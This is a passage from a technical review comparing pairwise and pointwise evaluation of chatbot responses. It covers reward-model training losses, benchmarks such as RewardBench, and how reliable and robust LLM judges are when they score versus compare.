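| xDial-IEval, comparisons | Accuracy without ties | 86.1% | 84.6% | 89.3% |
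| MT-Bench, comparisons | Accuracy without ties | 91.9% | 80.5% | 90.6% |
| Chatbot Arena, comparisons | Accuracy without ties | 81.3% | 69.0% | 79.5% |

MTDEval beats ArmoRM on every benchmark, so the new training helped. A version trained on labels from all five judges also did better than versions trained on labels from any one of them. But Tang and colleagues report no pointwise model trained on labels from the same judges, so we don't know how much of the gain came from comparison and how much from good labels on relevant dialogues.

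*FineD-Eval* combines three scorers, for coherence, likability and topic depth, each trained to score the better dialogue of a pair at least 0.1 higher. On FED, a benchmark of 125 dialogues, its Spearman correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.662, compared with 0.547 for DEAM, a pointwise evaluator. But the coherence scorer alone reached 0.530, so the lead seems to come from combining three scorers rather than from training on pairs.

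### When the test favours one kind

On MT-Bench, MTDEval is slightly better than GPT-4o at picking the preferred response but much worse at matching ratings. The two tests use different responses, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that MTDEval was trained only on pairs with the same user messages.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this kind of training. In their model, a rating is the sum of the response's merit, an offset shared by all responses to the same prompt, and noise. They compare regression on the ratings with regression on the differences between two ratings for the same prompt, which cancels the offset. When the learner chooses from a finite set of models, the error bound for regression on the ratings includes a term for any part of the ratings that no model in the set can fit, such as the offset. More data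 doesn't remove this term, but the bound for regression on differences doesn't include it. For linear models, however, taking differences can make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better.

The error that Lee and colleagues study concerns only differences between responses to the same prompt, so ignoring the offset does no harm there. Ignoring it can do a lot of harm when a test mixes prompts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 5, and two responses to a hard prompt deserve 1 and 2. A model trained on differences could score each pair 0 and 1. It would pick the better response in each pair, but over all four responses its scores would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings. A developer who wants to find the worst conversations of the day needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

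### A regression model without a pairwise rival

A recent system for predicting Alexa users' ratings got its best result from regression. Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, used about 13,000 dialogues from one team's chatbot in the fifth Alexa Prize challenge. They combined several kinds of evidence with XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, and tested the result on about 1,300 held-out dialogues:

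| Inputs | Pearson correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.225 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.264 |
| Seven features of the dialogue | 0.308 |
| Fine-tuned turn-by-turn evaluator | 0.325 |
| Features and turn-by-turn evaluator | 0.387 |
| Features, turn-by-turn evaluator and fine-tuned language model | 0.404 |

The seven features are the dialogue's length and six yes-or-no flags, such as whether the user got angry or the conversation kept returning to the same points. The turn-by-turn evaluator, a RoBERTa model called Panel of Experts, learns to predict the whole dialogue's rating from each chatbot reply and a few turns before it. It then averages these predictions to score the dialogue.

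This doesn't contradict the CMADE result, because every model in the table is pointwise. Conforto-López and colleagues tried the pairwise-trained FineD-Eval early on but dropped it when fine-tuning brought no improvement over Panel of Experts, and they give no figures for it. XGBoost can also train with a pairwise ranking loss, so comparing pairwise and pointwise training on the same features would be fairly easy.

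The correlation of 0.404 is hard to compare with CMADE's results, which are shares of pairs ordered correctly. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of r would put 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs in the right order, or about 63% for r = 0.404. This is close to the regressor's 64.0% in the CMADE study, but the CMADE figure measures agreement with experts rather than with users' own, noisier ratings. The conversion is also rough, because five-point ratings with many ties aren't normally distributed.

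In the CMADE study, every dialogue was ten turns long, so length couldn't help any model. Here, length and six simple flags did almost as well as the fine-tuned turn-by-turn evaluator, and adding them to that evaluator raised the correlation by 0.06. A pairwise model that read only the text could therefore do worse than this system just because it had less information.

### Turning comparisons back into scores

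A joint pair classifier only gives a verdict on each pair, but developers often need a ranking or a score. The most thorough way to get one is to compare every pair of responses and count each response's wins, as *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for working with LLM judges, does. N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 responses form 4,950.

Comparing each response with a few fixed references, as PairEval does, takes less computation. Zhou and Xu used 50 machine-written references and gave a reply 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) uses synthetic texts as references. Its scores agreed with human judgments about as well as those of leading pairwise evaluators, with a correlation 0.03 lower on dialogue and 0.03 higher on summaries. The references must be of suitable quality,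 because the comparisons can't separate good responses from excellent ones if both beat every reference.

A third method is to treat responses or systems as players and update their skill ratings after each match. The best-known version is Elo, which *MTalk-Bench* (2025) uses to rank speech models from human comparisons. Each model starts at 1000. If R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings, the expected result for A is

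E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)),

and after the match A's rating becomes

R(A) + K × (S − E(A)),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by 10. *MTalk-Bench* sets K to 4. A model with 1100 points has a 64% chance against one with 1000, so it gains 1.44 points if it wins and loses 2.56 if it doesn't.

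A small K limits the effect of one bad verdict, but it also makes the ratings adjust slowly. If A wins 64% of its matches against B and both start at 1000, the gap takes about 60 matches on average to reach 50 points, half its true size. *MTalk-Bench* uses matches more efficiently by pairing models with similar ratings, since their results are harder to predict. Zhou and Xu used Glicko-2, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and added a rule for draws. For single replies, their Glicko-2 scores were hardly better than those from the 50 references, with Spearman correlations of 0.473 and 0.461.

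For 100 responses, the costs are:

| Method | Model runs | Texts read |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response separately, as MTDEval does | 100 | 100 |
| Three references, both orders, as in PairEval | 600 | 1,200 |
| Skill ratings with at least 50 matches per response | 2,500 or more | 5,000 or more |
| Every pair once | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| 50 references, one order | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Every pair in both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 |

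A sorting algorithm could rank 100 responses with fewer than 600 comparisons, but it relies on consistent verdicts, which a joint pair classifier doesn't guarantee.

Comparing every pair of replies may not be worth the extra computation. When Park and colleagues did this for the 300 replies in DailyDialog-GRADE, PairEval's Spearman correlation rose only from 0.558 to 0.564, though its Pearson correlation rose more, from 0.478 to 0.558. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 89,700 model runs instead of 1,800.

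Long conversations are also hard to compare in pairs. The recordings in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) average 34 minutes, and two of them together don't fit into the context window of many models.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses both kinds of model to develop chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained a Bradley–Terry scorer and a joint pair classifier on human preferences between replies, both starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Only the scorer guides reinforcement learning. The team calculates a new chatbot's win rate with each model, so a chatbot that has merely learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes is less likely to pass.

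## What happens when ratings and comparisons cover the same responses?

When people carefully rated and compared the same responses, reward models trained by regression on the ratings were about as accurate as Bradley–Terry models trained on the comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia collected both kinds of label because no public dataset had both for the same responses.

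### Two labels for every pair

Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down their reasons. Wang and colleagues didn't offer a tie, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Annotators could refuse to choose only if both responses were too bad for the choice to be meaningful. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

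The researchers coded each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, they kept the three answers closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number. If these three answers spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. Answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This removed 10% of the pairs. Of the remaining pairs, 22% averaged out to 0, and the researchers excluded those from training too, which left 7,118 pairs.

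| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.489 |
| Closest three answers, without the widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that averaged 0 | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.791 |

Much of the rise from 0.489 to 0.878 follows from the cleaning itself, because three answers within two points of one another can't disagree badly on a scale from −3 to 3. Given how much preferences varied between pairs, kappa could hardly have been below 0.65 after this step. The ratings had probably also lost their outliers before the 0.791 was calculated, so 0.843 is the fairer figure to compare with it. The advantage for comparisons is then small, and it's unclear whether it existed before the cleaning.

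When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators can see differences in a comparison that are too fine for a five-point scale. They may be right, but the annotators had no tie option, so random choices could also produce a figure like 45.5%, depending on how many pairs had more than three annotators. If annotators see no difference and call one response slightly better at random, three of them will all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five they always will. The cleaning then keeps exactly those three. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, which would create consistent preferences without any difference in helpfulness.

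### Similar accuracy from either label

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A model's overall score is its average accuracy across four categories: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning.

| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
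| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |
| Model that reads both responses and names the better one | 90.0 |
| Model that reads both and explains its choice first | 88.1 |

The margin and weighted versions both use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ is the logistic function, the three losses are

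plain: −log σ(Δ),

margin: −log σ(Δ − m),

weighted: −m × log σ(Δ).

Weighting a pair by 3 has the same effect as including it three times in the training data. The margin loss instead asks for a larger gap between the scores. For a pair with a strength of 3, the losses are:

| Score difference Δ | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
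| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

When a pair's scores are in the right order and differ by 3, the margin loss still pushes them apart at half its maximum force, while the weighted loss pushes at about 5% of its maximum. The weighted loss is largest for clear mistakes on pairs with a clear preference. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make fewer errors on such pairs, so the weighting also reduces the influence of wrong labels. In the Gunrock ratings, too, wider gaps gave more reliable labels.

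Wang and colleagues conclude from the near-tie between 93.0 and 92.7 that the label format and training method don't matter much, as long as the model uses all the information in the labels. Plain Bradley–Terry training discards the strength of each preference, which would explain its lower score.

The scores are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. An accuracy near 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, and probably more, because every category counts equally whatever its size. The 0.3-point difference is negligible, and even the 1.5-point difference between regression and plain Bradley–Terry is at most about two standard errors. The researchers also tried three learning rates per model and reported the saved version that did best on RewardBench itself, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

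The two kinds of data aren't perfectly matched either. The regressor made two passes over the ratings, while the Bradley–Terry models made one pass over 6,766 pairs because more led to overfitting. Annotators also compared two responses right after rating them, so they were unlikely to prefer the one they had rated lower. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The models might have differed more if the comparisons had come from people who hadn't rated the responses.

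Still, the nine-point pairwise lead from the CMADE study does not appear here. The quality of the ratings is a likely reason, since each one averages the scores of several trained annotators instead of reflecting one customer's mood. But the model is also far larger and the task is different, so the ratings may not fully explain the change.

The models given both responses together did worst. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models have a harder task because they must implicitly score each response and then compare the scores. Most of the gap was in reasoning, where the better of these models scored 90.9 and plain Bradley–Terry scored 97.9. On harder chat they scored almost the same, 80.0 and 80.3.

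### Do real comparisons add anything to ratings?

The best model learned from ratings first and comparisons second. It scored 93.7, only 0.7 points above the regressor it started from, and that difference could be chance. The researchers raised the score to 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction comparison training had taken them, after trying about 30 distances. The reverse order gave 92.2, probably because a Bradley–Terry model's scores start far outside the rating scale, so regression begins with very large errors.

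Wang and colleagues also replaced the real comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings. Training on these pairs left the regressor at 92.9, no better than before.

The difference was larger for a chatbot trained with direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, the chatbot scored 40.4 when trained on real comparisons and 32.6 when trained on pairs worked out from ratings. The difference between the scores is more than three standard errors. On a second benchmark, Arena Hard, the scores were 52.8 and 47.7.

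These results count somewhat against the claim that format hardly matters. Regression on ratings may be as good as Bradley–Terry training on comparisons, but a developer who chooses to train on pairs seems to do better with comparisons that people made directly.

### Where RewardBench stands now

RewardBench is a pairwise test that checks whether a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so a model can pass even if its scores mean nothing on their own. The regressor thus matched the Bradley–Terry models on the kind of comparison they are trained to make, but RewardBench did not measure how well the regressor predicted the ratings themselves.

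The benchmark is also no longer relevant for the best reward models, some of which exceed 95%, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper points to clues to the preferred response in the data, such as different formatting in chosen and rejected maths answers. The model that scored 94.1 on this benchmark reached only 70.7 on the newer RM-Bench. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted, it scored 48.0, slightly worse than guessing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the weighted loss but has no regression model, so it doesn't show whether the near-tie would hold on a harder benchmark.

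*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) introduced a successor to RewardBench with new human-written prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Part of that drop comes from the format. Most of the 1,865 cases have one chosen and three rejected responses (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. Picking the best of four is also a comparison, so these cases don't test absolute scores either. Researchers were still using both versions in 2026.

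### Which scores can serve as a threshold?

A developer who wants to keep only responses above a certain quality can use the regressor's scores but not the Bradley–Terry model's. The regressor's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, the range the researchers used to code the ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 means mostly helpful and 0 means not helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering training data. They describe its scores as well calibrated but don't report how far the scores were from held-out ratings.

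Their best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65. The model had started from the regressor, and training on comparisons moved its scores off the rating scale. A response with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. The model could still pick the best of ten responses to one prompt, but no cutoff would have separated good responses from bad across prompts.

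Each training pair contained two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores did not change the loss. A mediocre answer to one prompt could therefore score higher than an excellent answer to another.

A score doesn't have a fixed meaning just because a model can produce it from a single item. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) still recommends Bradley–Terry models that score one image at a time for thresholding and filtering, because they don't need a second image. A threshold might work if the offset varies little between prompts, which a developer can check with some rated responses to many different prompts.

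Comparing responses to different prompts would also help, because it links the prompts' scores and leaves only one arbitrary constant, shared by all prompts. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons for another purpose, choosing the best response to a prompt, and found that they led to better choices than same-prompt comparisons. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when responses to the same prompt were very similar.

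### Learning from comparisons with a pointwise loss

Comparisons can also train an evaluator through a pointwise loss. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into its two responses, labeled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier on one response at a time. They used the log-odds of its prediction as the response's score. Neither the CMADE study nor *HelpSteer2-Preference* tried combining pairwise labels with a pointwise loss.

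Such a classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent. Better responses beat more opponents, so the estimates rank responses correctly if the opponents are random. If a mediocre response is compared only with terrible ones and a good response only with excellent ones, the mediocre response gets a 1 and the good one gets a 0.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Each newly trained model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The classifiers generally picked better responses, and their choices got worse more slowly as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer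 than 10% of the labels were wrong.

About 35% of the pair labels in the CMADE study contradicted the experts, which is well within the range where the classifiers did better. The CMADE classifier did badly, but it had to predict five separate ratings, so its poor result isn't evidence against this method. It is uncertain whether the advantage would hold with human annotators, because the simulated ones made most of their mistakes on close pairs, whereas people can also be careless about obvious ones. The result also may not apply to fine-tuning a large language model, because all the trained models were small networks or decision trees that used precomputed numerical summaries of the text.

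### Adding comparisons to a pointwise judge

Two papers from 2026 use comparisons only during training, to improve a model that scores one item at a time. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to decide whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no made-up facts. For each labeled response, another language model wrote a counterpart that should get the opposite label, and a third model checked the pair in both orders. The judge then trained on the labeled responses and the pairs together.

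The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" (F1 combines precision and recall), over six criteria:

| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two separately trained models with averaged weights | 86.6 |
| Labeled responses only | 87.9 |
| Labeled responses and pairs together | 90.4 |

Comparisons alone hardly helped, because knowing which of two responses is better doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Adding them to the labeled responses gave a gain of 2.5 points, ranging from about 1 point on safety to 4.7 on made-up facts.

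Zangooei and colleagues give two conditions for such a gain. First, the best weights for the pointwise task should already be nearly the best for the pairs, so that training on the pairs doesn't make the model worse at the pointwise task. Second, the pairwise loss should rise steeply when the model changes the features that decide the label, because the labeled responses leave those features uncertain. Pairs of responses that share a prompt and differ only in whether they meet the criterion should satisfy both.

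The conditions also explain why training on both together can beat averaging two models. Suppose the pointwise loss curves nine times as sharply as the pairwise loss for some weight. With equal amounts of each kind of data, joint training moves that weight only 10% of the way from the value that minimizes the pointwise loss to the value that minimizes the pairwise loss. Averaging moves it 50% of the way, even though the pairwise data constrain it only weakly. An earlier study found averaging better, but its comparisons came from a separate dataset. Zangooei and colleagues argue that averaging does well in that case because the two models make different errors, which partly cancel.

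It's less clear that the gain comes from comparison itself. The pairs add newly written responses, and the researchers didn't try adding these as ordinary labeled examples. The pairs also sometimes differ in more than one respect. In the paper's example, the response to a question about pickpocketing is a short set of tips, and its counterpart is a longer, formal refusal.

Some of the 3-point gain on the correctness criterion could also come from similarity between training and test answers. The data include a right and a wrong answer to each question, and one can be in the training set while the other is in the test set. The synthetic counterpart of a training answer may then closely resemble a test answer. Each model was also trained only once, so the reported variation leaves out differences between training runs.

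### Pretraining an essay scorer on pairs

In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) used comparisons as a first stage of training. Their data were 3,911 essays by English learners, rated from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They used the ratings to pair essays, mostly at least one point apart, and trained a small Llama model to rank each pair. The model then learned to predict the ratings. They tried eight versions, which differed in the number of pairs, the length of the first stage and how the second stage reused its results.

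| | Grammar | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa without pairs | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| Best of the eight versions | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| Versions that beat training without pairs | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

One version was best for syntax and another was best for the other two traits, but none of the eight beat the model trained without pairs on the average of all three. Hallaç and Oğul also report that the best version won in 11 of 15 tests, but they chose the best version separately for each test, after seeing the results. If all nine models differed only by chance, the best of the eight would win about 13 of the 15 tests.

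One reason for the weak result may be that the pairs added no information to the ratings the model also trained on. The pairs that Wang and colleagues derived from ratings added none either, and they didn't improve the regressor. Any gains came with new human comparisons or newly written responses.

Ranking the essays for a single pass in the first stage did slightly less harm than ranking them for up to ten, with an average kappa 0.002 to 0.017 higher depending on the version. Across 120 runs, accuracy at ranking pairs had a correlation of only 0.05 with the final kappa, so developers can't use ranking accuracy to decide when to stop the first stage and have to test the finished scorer.

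## Should a language model used as a judge compare or score?

An LLM judge can compare or score, since only the prompt has to change. Comparisons usually agree slightly better with human judgments, while scores are less affected by a change of tone. Both effects arise partly because scores are coarse and hide small differences, whether real or superficial. The choice also affects evaluators such as MTDEval that are trained on LLM judgments.

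### How a judge rates and compares

To get a rating, a developer gives the judge a reply, the conversation before it, a criterion and a scale such as 1 to 7. The simplest rating is the number the judge writes. Most replies then get one of a few numbers, so ties are common.

A finer method is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it before writing an answer. Liang and colleagues averaged their classifier's scores in the same way.

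Suppose the judge gives reply A a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, and reply B a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the weighted average is 6.4 for A and 5.6 for B.

Lawrence and colleagues tried both methods with the same prompt on replies from TopicalChat. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings, next to that of the best pairwise method they tested:

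| Judge | Written number | Weighted average | Best pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

With Llama, weighting scores by their probabilities closed most of the gap between scoring and pairwise comparison. But on news summaries, weighting lowered Llama's correlation from 0.34 to 0.32. Some commercial models also don't reveal the probabilities that weighting uses.

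To get a comparison, the developer shows the judge two replies and asks it to answer A or B, or sometimes C for a tie. Judges often favour a reply because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias, so developers usually ask twice, swapping the order the second time. The way they combine the two answers can change the result. Suppose the judge gives a reply a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. Averaging gives 55%, a narrow win, but counting the two verdicts separately gives each reply one win, a tie.

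LLM judges also differ widely in how often they call ties. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges compare pairs of cases. Each case consisted of a news post and a reader, and the judges predicted in which case the post would stir up the reader more. On the same 232,009 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro called ties 27% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol under 7%.

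### Where comparing agrees better

The largest advantage for comparing comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), a study of how closely a model's personal advice matched a human's approach to the same problem. Two judges, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, assessed six replies to each of 300 problems posted on Reddit for how comforting or challenging they were, and how far they supported a realistic view and the person's own decision. In one version, the judges scored every reply separately, including the human one. In the other, they compared each reply with the human one, in both orders.

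| | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two judges | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Same direction for a pair of replies | 88% | 75% |
| Accuracy against the majority of human rankings | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.69 |

Comparison has the advantage of an extra judgment, because the model judges each pair in both orders and the results are averaged. If the errors in the two judgments were independent, a single judgment would give a correlation of about 0.55, still well above the 0.36 for scoring.

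This task suits comparison unusually well. Under scoring, a mistake in rating the human reply changes the score that all six model replies are measured against, but a direct comparison doesn't need a separate score for the human reply. When the judges rated the quality of the advice, which requires no human reply, their separate scores correlated at 0.59 for replies from one model and 0.78 across models. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias, and comparison's lead over scoring is much smaller when people provide the standard.

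Shi and colleagues found a smaller gain with stronger judges. In their data, people had rated on scales from 1 to 7 how news posts made them feel: how activated, how much in control and how positive. The judges saw a post and a profile of the reader. They either predicted the rating or compared cases that shared a post or a reader, and an Elo system turned the comparisons into scores. The table shows how often each method put two cases in the same order as the human ratings:

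| Judge and feeling | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, activated | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4, in control | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, positive | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, activated | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in control | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, positive | 76.5% | 76.5% |

The average gain is 2.3 points, and it took about 47 comparisons for every direct score. The coarseness of direct scores could alone explain a gain of this size. Shi and colleagues counted a tied prediction as half right, and whole-number scores tie far more often than Elo scores. If a fifth of the pairs were tied under scoring, a method that ordered those pairs correctly 60% of the time would gain two points. A probability-weighted score might achieve that gain without any comparisons.

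A judge's scores can also be almost unrelated to quality. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot through matches against other models. To justify using comparisons, they had Qwen3-14B score creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. When the experts' rating rose by one point, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 on average. The judge gave a 3 in 42% of cases, and its scores explained 0.3% of the variation in quality.

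The team concluded that ranking by scores is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing, a difference that would be well over the threshold for preferring comparisons. That ratio is very uncertain because the calculation divides the random error in the scores by the slope of 0.028, which has a standard error of roughly 0.016. The true ratio could be about 2, or the scores could contain no information.

The ratio also makes the comparisons sound better than they were. The table shows their measured accuracy and the accuracy that the team's noise estimate implies for scores:

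| Gap between expert ratings | Comparing | Scoring (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 points | 63.5% | 52.2% |
| 3 points | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 points | 56.2% | 54.5% |

If a judge picks the better of two texts only 56% of the time when experts rated one 5 and the other 1, it isn't much use under either method. However, the last row covers only 53 pairs.

### Swaying a judge with tone

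The main evidence for scoring comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether two Llama and two Qwen models could ignore features irrelevant to the criterion when acting as judges. The models compared responses in both orders, with ties allowed, and scored them from 1 to 7, with scores weighted by probability.

One experiment used first-turn answers from MT-Bench. For each pair, Tripathi and colleagues noted which answer the judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in a different style, and asked the judge again. They told the rewriting model not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. The table shows how often the rewritten answer now won:

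| Style of the rewrite | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Polite and accommodating | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The three rates are surprisingly similar. Assertive rewrites were meant to leave no room for doubt and polite ones to be open to other views, so if judges favored particular tones, the rates should probably differ more. Perhaps any rewrite by a capable model helps, because it also makes a clumsy answer clearer. Some of the answers came from weak early models such as LLaMA-13B, and no automatic check can confirm that an open-ended answer stayed equally good after rewriting. Testing a neutral paraphrase would show how many of the reversals come from rewriting alone.

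A second experiment avoided this problem by using formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both answers in a pair followed all the instructions, but one had a distracting style. The judges were told to assess only the formatting, so a tie was the right verdict. Scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while comparing produced them in only 2% to 7%.

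### Robust or just coarse?

Low reversal rates and frequent ties don't by themselves show that scoring is better than comparison. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would tie every pair and never reverse a verdict, so it would look perfectly robust in both experiments even though it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

Rounding probably contributed to the ties. Two different texts would almost never have exactly the same weighted average, so Tripathi and colleagues must have rounded the scores before counting ties. If they also did this for MT-Bench, rounding would have turned some reversals into ties. Suppose two answers have unrounded scores of 5.4 and 5.9, and an assertive rewrite adds 0.7 to the weaker one. That answer now leads 6.1 to 5.9, but the rounded scores go from 5 against 6 to 6 against 6, which counts as a tie and not a reversal.

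Another result suggests that scoring really is robust to distracting style. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without distracting style, both methods usually picked the right answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, scoring stayed about as accurate as before, but comparing became much less accurate if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Scoring couldn't have stayed this accurate by giving every answer the same score.

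The paper's leaderboard test points the other way. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six chatbots by each method, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked more assertive. These chatbots rose sharply in the rankings when the judge compared answers and less when it scored them. But scoring had placed GPT-4, by far the strongest of the six, among the bottom three. Unless this is a misprint, the scores were stable partly because they barely distinguished the chatbots.

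Scoring seems robust when the criterion is concrete and a violation lowers the score by at least a point, as in counting broken formatting rules. It's less clear that this holds for the overall quality of a dialogue, where differences are often subtle and quality can depend on tone. For someone asking for advice, for example, it matters whether the reply is gentle or blunt.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

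Comparisons can also be unstable when the responses stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions, in random order. The judges also scored every response 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges still picked winners when comparing them. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for about a quarter of the questions, more than 20% did.

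The judges could declare a tie, although Yagubyan calls the comparisons forced choices. The highest rate of minority verdicts was 56%, which would be impossible with only two options.

Two equally good responses should each win half the time, so unstable verdicts may only mean that the judge detects no difference between them. A single such verdict is not evidence of a difference. It is more surprising that the judges were often consistent. On half of the questions, no more than about 5% of verdicts went against the majority, even though the average scores were generally close. Both responses averaged above 9 out of 10, so the scores had little room to separate them. The comparisons may have detected real differences that the scores missed, or the judges may have consistently favored an irrelevant feature.

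Repeating a comparison reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's verdicts, but doesn't correct a preference for assertive answers. Yagubyan found that a majority vote of 11 comparisons matched the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability on average. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, however, reversed the majority in 25% of the cases tested.

The paper also reports position bias, because "A" won most of the verdicts on 21 of the 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini. This result is hard to interpret. The order was random, yet all 50 verdicts were the same on 28% of questions, which suggests that "A" referred to a particular response rather than to whichever response came first in the prompt. If so, the judge may simply have preferred those responses.

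### Do inconsistent comparisons spoil a ranking?

Intransitivity, like position bias, is a sign of inconsistency. A judge is intransitive if it prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Scoring each item separately rules out intransitivity.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such errors matter less than their frequency suggests, because they occur mostly between items of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if item i is ahead of item j by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

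log P(i beats j) − log P(j beats i) = Δ.

With a gap of 0.2, the better item should win 55% of the time, so a wrong verdict is unsurprising and barely changes the fit of the ranking. With a gap of 3, the better item should win 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict counts 15 times as much.

In one simulation, all the judges picked the same winner as humans in 60% of pairs and differed only in where they made their mistakes. Those with more mistakes on widely separated pairs produced much worse rankings.

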